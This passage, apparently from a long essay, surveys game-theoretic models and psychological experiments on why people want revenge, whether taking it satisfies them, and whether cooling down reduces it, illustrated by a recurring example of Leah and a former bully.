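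| A trusts, B grabs, A retaliates | −1.5 | 0 |

Suppose that A cares only about her own payoff. After a grab she has −1, and retaliating would leave her with −1.5, so she never retaliates. B can work this out, so he would grab if she trusted him, because 2 is better than 1. A can work that out too, so she doesn't trust him, and both end up with 0 when both could have had 1. Threatening B beforehand would not help, because he knows that she would have no reason to carry out the threat.

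Now suppose that A wants cheats to suffer, and that cutting B's payoff by 2 is worth more than 0.5 to her. She would retaliate if B grabbed, leaving him with 0, so he shares. A can therefore trust him, and both get 1. Her desire has raised her payoff by 1, and she loses nothing because she never has to act on it. This gain doesn't include the pleasure she would have taken in retaliating, because natural selection works on the payoffs in the table, and a desire affects those only through what people do.

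All this assumes that B knows what A is like. If he knows only the probability *p* that she is vengeful, sharing gives him 1, while grabbing gives him 0 if she is vengeful and 2 if she is not, an average of 2(1 − *p*). He does at least as well by sharing when *p* is one half or more. So where most people are vengeful, B shares with everyone, including people who would never retaliate.

Non-vengeful people whom B takes for vengeful do better than the vengeful once B makes mistakes. Suppose B means to share but grabs by accident with probability *e*. A vengeful A then earns (1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × (−1.5), which is 1 − 2.5*e*. A non-vengeful A whom B takes for vengeful earns (1 − *e*) × 1 + *e* × (−1), which is 1 − 2*e*. If B slips one time in ten, the vengeful A earns 0.75 and the non-vengeful A earns 0.80. The difference is the 0.5 that A loses by retaliating, multiplied by the probability that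 B grabs.

The imitators therefore have more offspring, and the proportion of vengeful people falls. When it drops below one half, B starts grabbing from everyone, and people stop trusting him. Nothing in the game so far would stop vengeful people from declining, because an imitator saves 0.5 every time B grabs.

In *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, the economists Friedman and Singh (2003) call this the Viceroy problem, after a butterfly. Monarch butterflies feed on toxic milkweed, so birds learn to avoid them. The viceroy, which Friedman and Singh treat as a harmless lookalike, has almost the same markings and gets the same protection without eating milkweed. Once viceroys are common, however, a hungry bird benefits from trying a bite of anything orange and black.

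It is also hard to see how vengefulness could have started. At the game's four-to-one ratio, a mildly vengeful A might give up 0.1 to take 0.4 away from B. He would still make 1.6 by grabbing, so he would grab, and her revenge would only add to her losses. He has no reason to share unless she is willing to take away more than 1, which means giving up more than 0.25 herself. Selection would tend to remove any vengefulness weaker than that.

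### How the vengeful might survive

In a later paper, *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) look for a way vengefulness could last in a large population of strangers. The game above is a special case of theirs. They assume that people can partly read one another's temper, and that a fierce temper is easier to recognise than a mild one. If A becomes more vengeful, B is then more likely to notice that she is dangerous and to share, but she also gives up more to punish him whenever he grabs.

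"Equilibrium Vengeance" uses a concept called evolutionary perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the short run, everyone must do as well as they can given their beliefs, and those beliefs must fit the evidence, including the actual proportion of vengeful people. In the long run, all surviving types must also earn the same, and nobody with a different degree of vengefulness could earn more. Similarly, firms enter and leave an industry until no kind of firm in it is more profitable than another.

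The long-run condition rules out most of the candidate equilibria. In Friedman and Singh's numerical example, retaliation is more expensive than in the game above, and the vengeful spend 2 on it. If between 0.2 and 13.6 per cent of people are vengeful, there can be a short-run equilibrium in which only they trust B, and B tries to share only with people who look vengeful. The vengeful then earn 0.418 and the others −0.036, so the vengeful multiply until the pattern breaks down. If more than 75 per cent are vengeful, B shares with everyone, and the non-vengeful earn more, 0.855 against 0.760, so they multiply instead.

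A mixture of vengeful and non-vengeful As can last at the boundary, where B is indifferent between sharing with someone who looks harmless and grabbing from him. If B misreads one A in five in the original game, the boundary is at 80 per cent vengeful, because those who look harmless are then half vengeful people he has misread (a fifth of 80 per cent) and half non-vengeful people he has read correctly (four fifths of 20 per cent). Since B is indifferent, some Bs can share with everybody while others grab from anyone who looks harmless. If B also does the opposite of what he intends one time in ten, the two types of A earn the same when about 5.7 per cent of Bs are in the second group. The non-vengeful then suffer a grab 13.6 per cent of the time and the vengeful 10.9 per cent, but the vengeful lose more from each grab, and both types earn about 0.73.

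This calculation checks only that earnings are equal. A complete equilibrium also requires that no other degree of vengefulness would do better. In Friedman and Singh's main version, the vengeful people who survive are more vengeful than A in this game, and give up more than 1 each time they retaliate. Friedman and Singh prove that, under a wide range of conditions, there are exactly two long-run equilibria. One is a mixture of this kind, in which people trust each other and share the gains. In the other, nobody is vengeful or trusting, and nobody gains. So vengefulness is not guaranteed to evolve, even where it would benefit everyone.

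They also find that the proportion of vengeful people is higher when punishment requires a greater sacrifice, because each of them then does less damage for what she gives up, so it takes more of them to deter B.

In this equilibrium, the imitators survive as the non-vengeful minority. B can still tell the types apart better than chance, so the imitators don't take over. But Friedman and Singh take people's skill at reading one another as given, and acknowledge that a non-vengeful person with a better disguise would again have the advantage. They leave open whether anything could prevent this in a large population of strangers.

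Vengefulness may evolve more easily in small groups because, as Friedman and Singh argued in 2003, people who deal with one another repeatedly soon find out who really retaliates. Repetition could also explain how vengefulness got started. Suppose B expects that he and A will keep swapping roles, and that she will treat him as he treats her. Even if she isn't vengeful, he has reason to share as long as the next round counts for more than half as much to him as the present one, allowing for the chance that it never comes. If she would also spend 0.1 to take 0.4 from him, the next round need only count for more than three eighths as much. Mild vengefulness, though useless against strangers, therefore leads some partners to share who would otherwise have grabbed.

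Dealings with outsiders remain a problem, because each member of a feared group can avoid retaliating and rely on the group's reputation. Friedman and Singh suggest that groups deal with this by giving members who are as vengeful as the group's norm prescribes higher status, and with it first choice of things like home sites. This suggestion is more speculative than their mathematics. They also suspect that vengefulness is adjusted mostly by culture, for example through the moral codes of families, and that genes contribute things like the capacity for anger. If so, natural selection may explain why people can be vengeful without explaining how vengeful a particular person is.

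Selection could also have produced punishment without vengefulness. Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, simulated groups of four playing a public goods game with costly punishment. The players started out neither contributing nor punishing. Those who ran out of money died, and newcomers replaced them, inheriting the survivors' traits with small mutations. In one version, players changed how much they punished only when they had contributed at least as much as the others and come away with no more. These players ended up punishing about as much as real people do in experiments. They had no wish to see anyone suffer, and reacted only to being worse off than they deserved. However, Hetzer and Sornette gave them this reaction at the start, so the simulation doesn't show whether it would have outcompeted vengefulness.

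### Anger as a commitment device

A commitment device makes a threat or promise believable by ensuring that the person who makes it will carry it out. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions are such devices. As Collins (2012) summarises the proposal in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, guilt keeps people from cheating even when cheating would serve their interests, and anger drives them to punish cheats even when it would serve their interests not to. Thomas Schelling had analysed threats long before, but *Credible Threats* (2025) points out that he assumed people could commit themselves. Frank's idea explains how they can. B would not believe a threat from a selfish A, but if A has a temper, B can expect her to retaliate even if she hasn't threatened to.

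Frank began his book with a massacre from the feud between the Hatfield and McCoy families. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes the killers' revenge as unnecessary and self-defeating, since it brought revenge on them in turn. According to the article, the key to Frank's theory is the distinction between immediate self-interest and ultimate reward. A family known for vengeance might be left alone for decades and then lose several sons in a single feud.

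A reviewer in The New York Review of Books saw an apparent paradox in the claim that people driven by such feelings do better than selfish calculators. Much of the paradox disappears if we separate having the desire from acting on it. In the trust game, A benefits from being the kind of person who retaliates, and the benefit comes before B chooses. Retaliating always leaves her 0.5 worse off. So someone can be glad to have a vengeful temper and still regret every time she gave in to it.

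If Frank is right, we should also expect the desire for revenge to persist when someone realises that retaliating will gain her nothing, at least for as long as it takes to retaliate. If A's desire disappeared once she told herself, after a grab, that the damage was done and retaliation was no use, a B who knew her well would count on this and grab. Her desire can deter him only if it outlasts that realisation. It need not be as persistent if she finds out that B never grabbed anything, and Frank's argument gives no reason to think that it would survive years of reflection.

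*Emotions as strategic signals* examines how much of Frank's theory can be kept without its game theory. The article interprets Frank as relying on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", the idea that a rational person can adopt a policy of cooperating with people who share it, and stick to it even when cheating would bring a higher payoff. It considers the criticism of that idea devastating. A common form of the criticism is that the payoffs in a game are supposed to include everything a player cares about, so a rational player has no reason to choose the lower one.

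The objection does not apply to the vengeful A. She prefers B's suffering to her 0.5, so she isn't choosing against her own preferences when she retaliates. But this reply works only if her desire is terminal. If she wanted B to suffer only to stop him from grabbing, she would have no reason to keep wanting it after he had grabbed and left for good.

### Revenge as deterrence

In Friedman and Singh's account, strangers share because they can see a vengeful temper in advance. The psychologists McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*, instead emphasise what people learn from retaliation after it happens. They propose that humans evolved a system for revenge whose function is to deter others from harming the avenger or her kin and allies. By function they mean the effect that caused the system to evolve, which may be quite different from the avenger's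 own aim. She could want her enemy to suffer purely for its own sake, and have this desire because ancestors who had it suffered fewer attacks.

One account of the mechanism uses a "welfare tradeoff ratio", which measures how much one person values another's welfare compared with his own. If B values A's welfare half as much as his own, he will accept a gain of 1 for himself even if she loses up to 2. When he harms her on purpose for a small gain, she learns that he values her welfare less than she thought. Revenge teaches him to be more careful, although he need not become fonder of her. People often treat a colleague they fear with consideration at work, for example, but criticise him in private.

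If B harms A by accident, A learns nothing about how B regards her, so on this account the harm should not set off the desire for revenge. Facts about the offender's intentions should then affect the desire much more than facts about whether revenge is still useful.

McCullough and colleagues collect a good deal of evidence that the prospect of retaliation restrains people. In ultimatum games, where the other player can reject the offer, proposers typically offer about 40 per cent of the money, but they give about 28 per cent when the other player has to accept. In a 1977 experiment, male students received harsh criticism of an essay and returned a day later to give the critic what they believed were electric shocks. They chose weaker shocks if they expected to change places with him afterwards.

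Victims also seem to care about their reputations. When two men argue in the street, the argument is twice as likely to turn violent if a third person is present. Revenge is found almost everywhere. In one survey of 186 societies, 90 per cent practised blood feuds or private redress, or had formally outlawed them in favour of courts.

All this fits the deterrence account, but most of it also fits other accounts. People could learn from experience that retaliation works and that a reputation for weakness is dangerous, without an evolved system for revenge. The street arguments may also turn violent because the third person joins in or eggs the others on.

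Revenge is harder to explain when it cannot deter anyone. Drivers attack other drivers whom they will never meet again. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, players in a public goods game changed groups after every round, so they could not benefit from reforming a free-rider, yet they still paid to punish free-riders. Fehr and Gächter described this punishment as altruistic, because it benefits the free-rider's future partners. McCullough and colleagues think it is more likely revenge that has misfired. They argue that our ancestors mostly dealt with the same few people repeatedly, so a system that evolved in those conditions still produces anger in a laboratory full of strangers.

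They support this reading with two observations. First, if people punished for the sake of later partners, they should stop towards the end of an experiment, when no partners remain, but several studies found that they keep punishing. Second, people are much less willing to punish on behalf of others. In a game where participants could punish people in their own group or in other groups, 90 per cent spent nothing on punishing members of other groups, and participants spent about seven times as much on punishing free-riders in their own. But some onlookers do pay to punish, including in the experiment reported earlier in which punishment stayed secret, and self-protection doesn't readily explain why.

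Revenge also provokes revenge. If two players answer every defection with a defection, a single mistake can leave them punishing each other indefinitely. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, for forgiveness, which holds revenge back when the relationship is worth keeping and the offender seems unlikely to offend again. If they are right, giving up a desire for revenge is sometimes as much a product of evolution as having one, and needn't result from reasoning.

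### The critics of the deterrence account

In one of the more than twenty commentaries published with the article, the economist Herbert Gintis disputes the claim that punishing strangers is a misfire. People today can readily tell whether a situation affects their reputation, and they cooperate much more when it does. If that ability evolved, our ancestors must often have been in situations where their reputation was not at stake. Hunter-gatherers can act unobserved, for instance by hiding a kill from the others. Gintis also argues that the evidence on prehistoric climate, migration and causes of death counts against the idea that our ancestors lived in small groups whose members stayed together all their lives.

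He proposes that people take revenge when someone has wronged them morally, not simply hurt them. On this view, humans evolved a capacity to adopt their group's norms as their own values, and they punish violations because they hold those values. That would explain the onlookers who pay to punish. It would also make the desire for revenge more open to argument, since a person can come to think a norm is mistaken.

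Gintis's first objection is weaker than it looks, because noticing that nobody is watching could reduce the desire for revenge without eliminating it, which would be compatible with both accounts. His second is stronger, because if our ancestors could often act unseen, natural selection had many chances to adapt the desire to those situations.

In another commentary, Dellis and Spurrett question whether there is a special system for revenge, since a general tendency to return good for good and harm for harm would explain the same behaviour. They would change their minds if, for example, some patients with brain damage could still repay kindness but no longer responded to exploitation, or the reverse. They also doubt that ratios can capture revenge, because avengers tend to want a definite amount, such as an eye for an eye. If a ratio were what mattered, someone who would pay one dollar to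 make an enemy lose ten should also pay a million to make him lose ten million.

Barclay accepts the main idea but warns against concluding that every act of revenge is useful. People misjudge harms and intentions, and selection may also have biased them towards the less harmful error. Where exploitation is common, it can be safer to retaliate too often than too rarely. So a person with a healthy tendency to take revenge could still, in a particular case, want far more revenge than would benefit her. Barclay adds that excessive forgiveness can be just as maladaptive, but that people tend not to see it as an error because they like it.

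### Rats, territories and the war of attrition

The philosopher Isaac Wiegman thinks that the deterrence account places the origin of revenge too late in evolutionary history. If revenge depends on telling deliberate harm from accidents, it can hardly be older than the primates, since few other animals have shown that they can make the distinction. But in *Payback without Bookkeeping*, he points to very similar behaviour in rats. A male rat that has settled in a territory attacks unfamiliar males that enter. If the intruder can't escape, the attacks can go on for almost an hour, long after it has adopted a defensive posture. By then further attacks should have little deterrent value, because a rat that has lost one fight is already more likely to give way in the next. Rats that have never fought before do the same, so they cannot have learned that attacking is beneficial.

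Wiegman explains this behaviour with the war of attrition, a model from biology. Two animals want the same resource, both lose more the longer they fight, and the one that persists longer gets it. No fixed persistence time is stable. If all the others give up after five minutes, an animal that holds out a few seconds longer will win every time, and if an animal would lose more in five minutes of fighting than the resource is worth, it does better to leave at once. The stable strategy is to be prepared to fight for a random time, such that the loss from fighting that long would on average equal the value of the resource.

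Settling disputes this way leaves the animals no better off on average. Suppose the resource is worth 10. Each animal wins half its fights, which brings in 5 on average, but it also loses 5 on average by fighting, so it gains nothing. If the animals could toss a coin instead, each would gain 5 on average without fighting. Ownership can take the place of the coin. If the animal that got there first always keeps the resource, and each animal is the owner in about half of its disputes, each still gains about 5 on average.

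But the convention lasts only if owners enforce it. If owners gave way whenever an intruder refused to leave, a mutant that ignored ownership would win nearly every dispute with hardly any effort. Owners therefore need what Wiegman calls a reserve strategy of fighting convention-breakers for a random time of the kind just described. They also need to fight without first learning that it benefits them. When almost everyone respects the convention, owners have few chances to learn this, and the mutants could spread before most owners did. So selection would favour an inborn readiness to attack trespassers, whether or not the attack brings any immediate benefit. Wiegman takes this to be the origin of anger and vengefulness.

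On this theory, revenge originally evolved because it kept strategies that break the convention from spreading through the population, not because it protected the individual avenger. Wiegman supports this with a thought experiment about the opposite convention, under which whoever comes second gets the resource. Newcomers would then attack owners who refused to hand it over. These attacks wouldn't protect anyone's possessions, but they would enforce the convention, just as owners' attacks do under the usual one.

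The theory is simpler than its rival, and it doesn't require a record of who values whom. It can also explain why toddlers get angry when they lose something they have found. Wiegman suggests that humans have kept the old motive and attached it to much more complicated expectations, including moral ones. He allows that evolution may later have adapted the motive for deterrence, so both theories can be partly true.

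The evidence from rats is less decisive than it may seem. In the wild, a beaten intruder would run away and the resident would stop attacking. An experimenter who blocks the exit creates a situation that was rare in the rats' evolution, so the hour of biting could be a misfire of a system for deterrence, or simply for driving rivals out. Wiegman himself grants that evolved motives need not be perfectly suited to their function.

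Wiegman's account also doesn't fully explain vengefulness as defined here. His "payback motives" drive an animal to attack without regard to the benefits, but he says they need not include a wish for the other to suffer. A rat that attacks until the intruder is gone may have no such wish. Even if he is right about the origin of payback, we still need to explain why people want wrongdoers to suffer when they are already gone.

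### When nobody will ever know

Someone who learns all this can tell when her desire for revenge might serve a purpose. It can do so when the offender may offend again and will know who retaliated, when onlookers might otherwise take advantage of her, or when strangers can sense her temper before they decide how to treat her. The desire mattered most where there were no police or courts to deter offenders. Even today, the neighbourhoods of St Louis with the most poverty and unemployment have the highest rates of retaliatory killing, according to a study that McCullough and colleagues cite, although violence of every kind may be more common there.

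None of these conditions holds in an anonymous encounter that will never be repeated. The offender could not have seen the victim's temper beforehand, he will not find out who hurt him, and nobody else will hear of it. Leah's secret vote against Mateo, who bullied her, comes close to this. He has known her for years and might have been wary of her temper, but neither he nor anyone else will learn from the vote to treat her better. Her desire for revenge may still be strong, because it is a response to the injury and does not depend on an expected benefit, which is what made it useful on Frank's account.

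Leah has learned what may have caused her to want Mateo to suffer, but nothing new about him or what he did. The models don't show whether such an origin discredits the desire, because A's temper is fixed in them and A cannot learn where it came from and reconsider.

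## What do people want from revenge, and does it satisfy them?

Leah may want revenge because she thinks that losing the money will teach Mateo a lesson, or that she will feel better once his project has failed. To the extent that her desire rests on such beliefs, it is instrumental, and the facts could undermine it. In *What Does Revenge Want?*, McCullough (2015) argues that the desire for revenge evolved because it deters harm, but this evolved function need not be the avenger's own aim. To find out what people want from revenge, psychologists have varied what a punishment can achieve and observed whether people still choose it.

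### What people consider when they punish

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, studied people's motives by varying the details of a crime, because people who are asked directly why they punish tend to agree with every respectable reason. If the aim is deterrence, crimes that are hard to detect need heavier penalties. To an offender who simply multiplies a fine by the chance of having to pay it, a 50% chance of a $1,000 fine is as much of a threat as a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine. If the aim is to give offenders what they deserve, the penalty should depend on how bad the crime was and whether the offender had an excuse, not on how hard the crime was to detect.

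In the first experiment, 336 Princeton students read about a crime and rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 to 7. Some read about a grave offence, such as dumping toxic waste for profit, and others about a milder one, such as embezzlement. The average rating was 5.4 for the graver offences and 4.1 for the milder ones. Ratings barely changed with how hard the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get, although a punishment nobody hears about cannot deter others.

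A second experiment, with 329 students, used starker contrasts and had the same result. Afterwards, 96 of the students sentenced the offender twice more, once as a supporter of just deserts and once as a supporter of deterrence. Their just-deserts ratings averaged 3.7, close to their original average of 3.8. As supporters of deterrence they chose harsher punishments, averaging 4.8, but they did so whether or not the crime was hard to detect.

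People in these experiments did care about preventing crime. In the third, 351 students decided how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and how much into preventing future embezzlement, and they gave prevention higher priority (5.5 against 4.2). But they wanted more prevention when the embezzler had kept the money for himself than when he had passed it on to underpaid workers, and they didn't want more when the crime was hard to detect. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) had already found something similar about dangerous offenders. Recommended sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence, but not with how likely the offender was to do it again.

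Perhaps the students did want deterrence and failed to think through what it requires. When asked in a preliminary survey, 68 per cent of students recognised that detection rates are relevant to deterrence, so better reasoning might have changed the sentences recommended in the study. But Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson cite earlier research in which people who believed in deterrence kept their views on the death penalty even when they received strong evidence that it does not deter. Deterrence was probably never their main reason for those views. None of the crimes had hurt the students, however, and they gave up nothing by recommending a sentence, so their answers are better evidence about retribution than about revenge.

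### Punishing someone who will never find out

The experiment by Crockett and colleagues, in which people paid to punish in secret, is closer to revenge because some of the punishers were victims. Each of 111 men in Zürich played 54 one-off games in which he and a bystander could both entrust 5 Swiss francs to a third player. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the third player could return half of it, a quarter or nothing. The participant then received another 5 francs, and each franc he spent on punishment took two from the third player. In some games, the third player would get a letter about the punishment. In others, he would never find out, even from his payment, because many combinations of choices led to the same sum.

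Even in secret, participants punished players more for returning nothing than for returning a fair share. To test whether participants only wanted to even up the earnings, Crockett and colleagues included games in which a computer decided how much to return. Participants spent more on secret punishment when the other player had chosen to keep everything than when the computer had made that choice, and the difference was larger when the participants themselves were the victims. Neither dislike of inequality nor general spite can explain this difference. Some people apparently want a person who has wronged them to lose money even if the loss will never influence anyone's behaviour.

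Participants punished more when the other player would find out. Deterrence is one explanation, but Crockett and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have wanted to hurt the player's feelings.

The men described their motives rather differently, rating retributive motives only 1.75 on average on a five-point scale, against 3.06 for deterrence. Those who said they cared about deterrence tended to spend more on open than on secret punishment, with a correlation of 0.42. But the men's ratings of their retributive motives had almost no correlation (0.02) with how much more they spent on secretly punishing deliberate unfairness than on punishing the computer's choices. They may have been embarrassed by these motives or unaware of them. In Science News' *Why people punish*, Kevin Carlsmith says of a later study with mock jurors that "people don't seem to know why they punish". So Leah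 could sincerely deny that she wants revenge and be wrong, and she would need more than introspection to find out.

### Does the offender have to understand?

People may prefer open punishment because they want the offender to know why he is suffering. Gollwitzer and Denzler (2009), in *What makes revenge satisfactory*, compared this idea with a simpler one, that victims are satisfied when the offender suffers, even through bad luck. They varied whether the offender suffered through the participant's revenge or through fate, and whether he signalled that he understood the reason. They measured satisfaction indirectly, by how quickly participants recognised words connected with aggression. People recognise such words faster while they have an aggressive goal than after they have achieved it. Participants seemed to have achieved their goal when they had taken revenge and the offender had signalled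 that he understood. According to In-Mind's *On the dark and bright sides to vengeance*, revenge without this understanding did not make aggressive thoughts any less accessible.

Jarrett (2011), in *What makes revenge sweet?*, describes three further experiments by Gollwitzer, Meder and Schmitt, who asked people how satisfied they felt. In the first, 83 students received an unfairly harsh mark from a fictitious partner, and some could then cut the partner's pay. Those who took revenge this way were no more satisfied than students whose partner lost money in a lottery, which supports the simpler idea. But avengers who received a message in which the partner admitted his fault tended to be more satisfied than those who received no message. In the second experiment, only a lottery could punish the partner. Students were more satisfied when he lost money than when he gained it, but only if he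 acknowledged that he had deserved the loss.

The clearest result came from the third experiment, in which a partner claimed most of the raffle tickets that he and a student had earned together, and the student could reduce his share. Students who reduced it were more satisfied than those who did not, but only if the partner's message showed that he understood why he was punished. Since the students chose whether to punish, the two groups may have differed from the start.

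Victims seem most satisfied when the offender also changes his ways. Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer (2014), in *Get the Message*, found that victims were most satisfied when the offender both acknowledged why they had punished him and showed a better moral attitude. Fischer, Twardawski and colleagues, in *Revenge enables reconciliation*, report that a message of moral change made victims more satisfied and more willing to make peace than a message that restored their sense of power.

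The raffle experiment can't establish that victims want the offender to suffer only so that he will understand, or that they would gladly accept understanding without suffering, because the satisfied avengers had both punished their partner and received his acknowledgement. But the difference between wanting suffering and wanting understanding matters for reflection. Suppose Leah learned that Mateo already understood what he had done to her and was ashamed of it. She would have nothing left to seek if she had only wanted him to understand, but she would still have a reason to vote against him if she wanted him to lose something he cares about.

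Someone can want an offender to understand without wanting to deter him. In many westerns the hero tells the villain why he has come just before shooting him, so he can't be trying to change how the villain behaves in future. Leah's secret vote sends Mateo no message. So if she mainly wants him to understand, she has chosen a method that cannot work, and she could realise this without learning anything new.

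### Expected and actual feelings

Secret punishment can neither deter an offender nor teach him anything, but people might still choose it because they hope to feel better. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, 2008) tested whether that hope is realistic. Students played a public goods game with computer-simulated players. One of these players urged everyone to contribute, then stopped contributing herself and finished with $5.59, while the participants averaged $2.51. The students were in three groups of 15. The first group could then pay to reduce her earnings by three cents for every cent they spent. The second never heard of this option, and the third predicted how they would feel if they had it.

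Of the 15 students who could punish the free-rider, 14 did. The students who could punish averaged 3.52 on a mood scale from 1 to 7, where higher is better, while those who could not averaged 4.79. The forecasters had predicted 4.53. Yet everyone who could punish believed they would have felt worse without the chance. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert think punishing lowered the students' mood partly because it kept them thinking about the free-rider.

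They repeated the experiment with 75 students and again found that punishers felt worse on average than students who could not punish (3.74 against 4.58). This time another group watched a fellow player punish the free-rider, and their average of 4.33 did not differ reliably from that of students who saw no punishment. Punishing the free-rider did not noticeably improve students' moods, and it made them feel worse only if they had inflicted the punishment themselves.

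The groups were small, and students in the comparison group did not know that punishment was possible, so the experiments did not really compare revenge with restraint. Those students had no decision to make and less reason to dwell on what the free-rider deserved. The revenge was also incomplete, because punishers in the first experiment spent 51 cents on average to take $1.53 from the free-rider and still ended up with about half as much as she had. Some of their irritation may have come from seeing a cheat win anyway.

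The punishers differed most from the comparison group in how vengeful they felt. They scored about two points higher, so taking revenge had not ended their desire for it.

The free-rider also never replied to her punishers. Funk and colleagues found that people could accurately predict their own satisfaction if they knew whether the offender would acknowledge their reason for punishing. So people may overestimate how good revenge will feel because they wrongly expect the offender to understand why they punished him, rather than because they misjudge their own feelings. Gollwitzer says in an Association for Psychological Science feature that revenge is generally unlikely to satisfy the avenger.

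Other researchers have found that revenge brings some pleasure. Chester and DeWall (2017), in *Combating the sting of rejection with the pleasure of revenge*, found that people retaliate after social rejection to repair their mood, and that this works, based on six studies with 1,516 people. But as Fradera (2017) points out in *Revenge really is sweet*, rejected people may also lash out at people who had nothing to do with the rejection. Someone who would be just as content to hurt a bystander wants relief rather than revenge.

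*Sweet Revenge Feels Less Bitter* measured the pleasure of revenge indirectly, since people may not report it accurately. Participants judged how pleasant an unfamiliar symbol was, and their feelings about what had just happened affected the judgement. Those who wanted revenge reacted more positively after punishing a person who had provoked them with unpleasant noise than after punishing somebody else. In the second experiment, however, reactions were most positive when nobody was punished. According to the German science news service idw, Eder and Mitschke concluded that revenge is "neither wholly sweet nor wholly bitter".

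*Feeling Bad About Feeling Good?* (Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 2024) cites similar findings by Eadeh and colleagues (2017), in which avengers felt satisfaction but also dejection, irritation and worry. According to Wang and colleagues, any relief is often short-lived because remorse or fear of counter-revenge sets in.

People may already know much of this. In an experiment by Dyduch-Hazar and Gollwitzer, 986 Polish students read about someone whose romantic partner had betrayed them. On a seven-point scale, they expected a victim who took revenge to feel guiltier the next day than one who did not (3.47 against 2.32) and less happy (2.86 against 3.63). But when Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert asked 98 students to imagine themselves in the free-rider game, the students predicted that punishing the free rider would raise their mood from 2.36 to 4.33. The comparison is rough because betrayal and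 free-riding are very different offences, but people may overlook the unpleasant side of revenge when they imagine taking it themselves. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy would correct this sort of oversight.

### The pill that supposedly fixed people's moods

Learning how revenge feels can weaken the desire for it only if people want revenge for the feeling. Bushman, Baumeister and Phillips (2001), in *Do People Aggress to Improve Their Mood?*, tested whether they do. Participants received insulting criticism and then had a chance to respond aggressively. Beforehand, the experimenters gave some of them a pill and said it would keep their mood from changing for about an hour. The duration comes from In-Mind's *Anger Management*, an account by one of the researchers. The pill had no such effect, but participants who believed it did had reason to think that retaliating would bring no relief.

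In the first study, participants whom the experimenters had persuaded that venting anger is good for people responded more aggressively to the insult than a control group did, unless they had taken the pill. A second study found much the same among people who habitually vent their anger, and a fifth replicated both results. Retaliating did not bring the relief participants hoped for, at least in the one study that measured mood afterwards. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert report that the participants who retaliated most severely because they believed in venting ended up in a worse mood.

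The pill changed nothing about the critic or the insult, so participants who simply wanted the critic to suffer had just as much reason to retaliate after taking it. Its effect therefore suggests that some of the aggression was an attempt to feel better. But the pill eliminated only the extra aggression that came with a belief in venting, so participants who took it may still have wanted to hit back. They could also have planned to retaliate later, when the pill had worn off. Some may have blamed the pill for their bad mood and become less angry with the critic.

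NeoAcademic's *playing violent video games for a release that never comes* (2010) describes experiments by Bushman and Whitaker that also suggest angry people look for relief. Angry participants found violent video games more attractive if they believed that venting helps. Playing a game does not hurt the person who made them angry, so a wish to see that person suffer can't explain the attraction.

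When the offence is an injustice, the hope of relief may matter much less. According to In-Mind's *When does revenge taste sweet?*, Gollwitzer and Bushman found that participants punished a wrongdoer whether or not they expected it to improve their mood. The article's explanation is that people punish to restore justice and feel satisfied when the wrongdoer gets what he deserves. This need not contradict the earlier studies, since people may retaliate against an insult partly to feel better but punish an injustice mainly because they think the offender deserves it.

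People who expect pleasure from revenge don't necessarily want it only for the pleasure. If Leah didn't care whether Mateo suffered, she would not enjoy hearing that his project had failed. Similarly, a football fan enjoys a victory because she wanted her team to win. If a pill prevented her from enjoying the match, she might not bother to go, but she would still want her team to win. The behavior of the participants who took the mood-fixing pill is therefore not conclusive evidence of what they wanted, because they may have decided that retaliating was not worth the trouble while still wanting the critic to suffer as much as before.

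### What information could correct

The expectation that revenge will bring relief is the part of the desire most clearly open to correction. It is often mistaken, especially when the offender gives no sign of understanding, and people who stop expecting relief sometimes become less aggressive. Information could also correct the belief that the offender will understand, or that punishing him will prevent future wrongs. But correcting the belief about prevention may have little effect, because people base their choice of punishment on prevention much less than they say.

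At least some people seem to want a person who deliberately did wrong to lose something for it, and to want this for its own sake. They punish even when the offender will never know, and apparently even when they don't expect punishing to improve their own mood. They do respond to facts about the offence itself, punishing less when a computer made the choice or when an embezzler gave the money to underpaid workers.

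All of this evidence comes from minor wrongs in a laboratory or written descriptions of crimes, so we can learn little from it about how strong the terminal part is after years of bullying. The experiments with the pill also relied on a false statement about a single hour. It would be closer to reflection to tell angry people, truthfully, that avengers often feel worse afterwards, give them time to take it in, and then let them choose, but none of these experiments did that.

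## Do people punish less after cooling down or thinking longer?

People who advise sleeping on a grievance assume that waiting will reduce an angry person's desire for revenge. In most experiments, people can punish within minutes of the offence, so some of their vengefulness may be a passing effect of anger. To test this, researchers have made people wait, hurried them, given them a second task to do at the same time and disrupted part of their brains. The results conflict, partly because these treatments change different things.

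### Hot and cold states

Loewenstein called people's misjudgements across hot and cold states the empathy gap. A hungry shopper buys too much food for the week, and a shopper who has just had lunch buys too little. The hungry shopper knows she will soon have eaten, but she can't imagine not wanting the food. The gap also affects how people see their own past and one another. A man who has calmed down may be unable to explain why he slammed the door, and a neighbour who was calm throughout may find it even harder to understand.

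Calm people can be as wrong as angry ones about whether a desire for revenge will last. On holiday, Leah may say she is over Mateo's bullying, then be surprised by her own fury when he next interrupts her in a meeting. To learn what people want when calm or angry, researchers therefore have to put them in that state and see what they choose, not just ask them to predict it.

Waiting may let a person's anger fade, and it gives them more time to reason even if it doesn't. How well they use that time depends on their mental capacity, which tiredness or a competing task can reduce. Suppose Leah has a two-hour train journey after an insult. She has time to think, but if she spends it rereading Mateo's messages, she may arrive angrier than she set out. The next morning she may be calm but have only ten seconds to answer an email about his project, or she may be calm and have the whole morning but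 be looking after a crying baby. Reflection requires calm, time and mental capacity, and few experiments change one of them while holding the others fixed.

### Ten minutes and a day

The best-known evidence that waiting reduces punishment comes from *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010; journal version 2011). 168 students in Maastricht played the ultimatum game with €10. All responders saw their offer immediately. Half accepted or rejected it straight away, and the other half first filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes.

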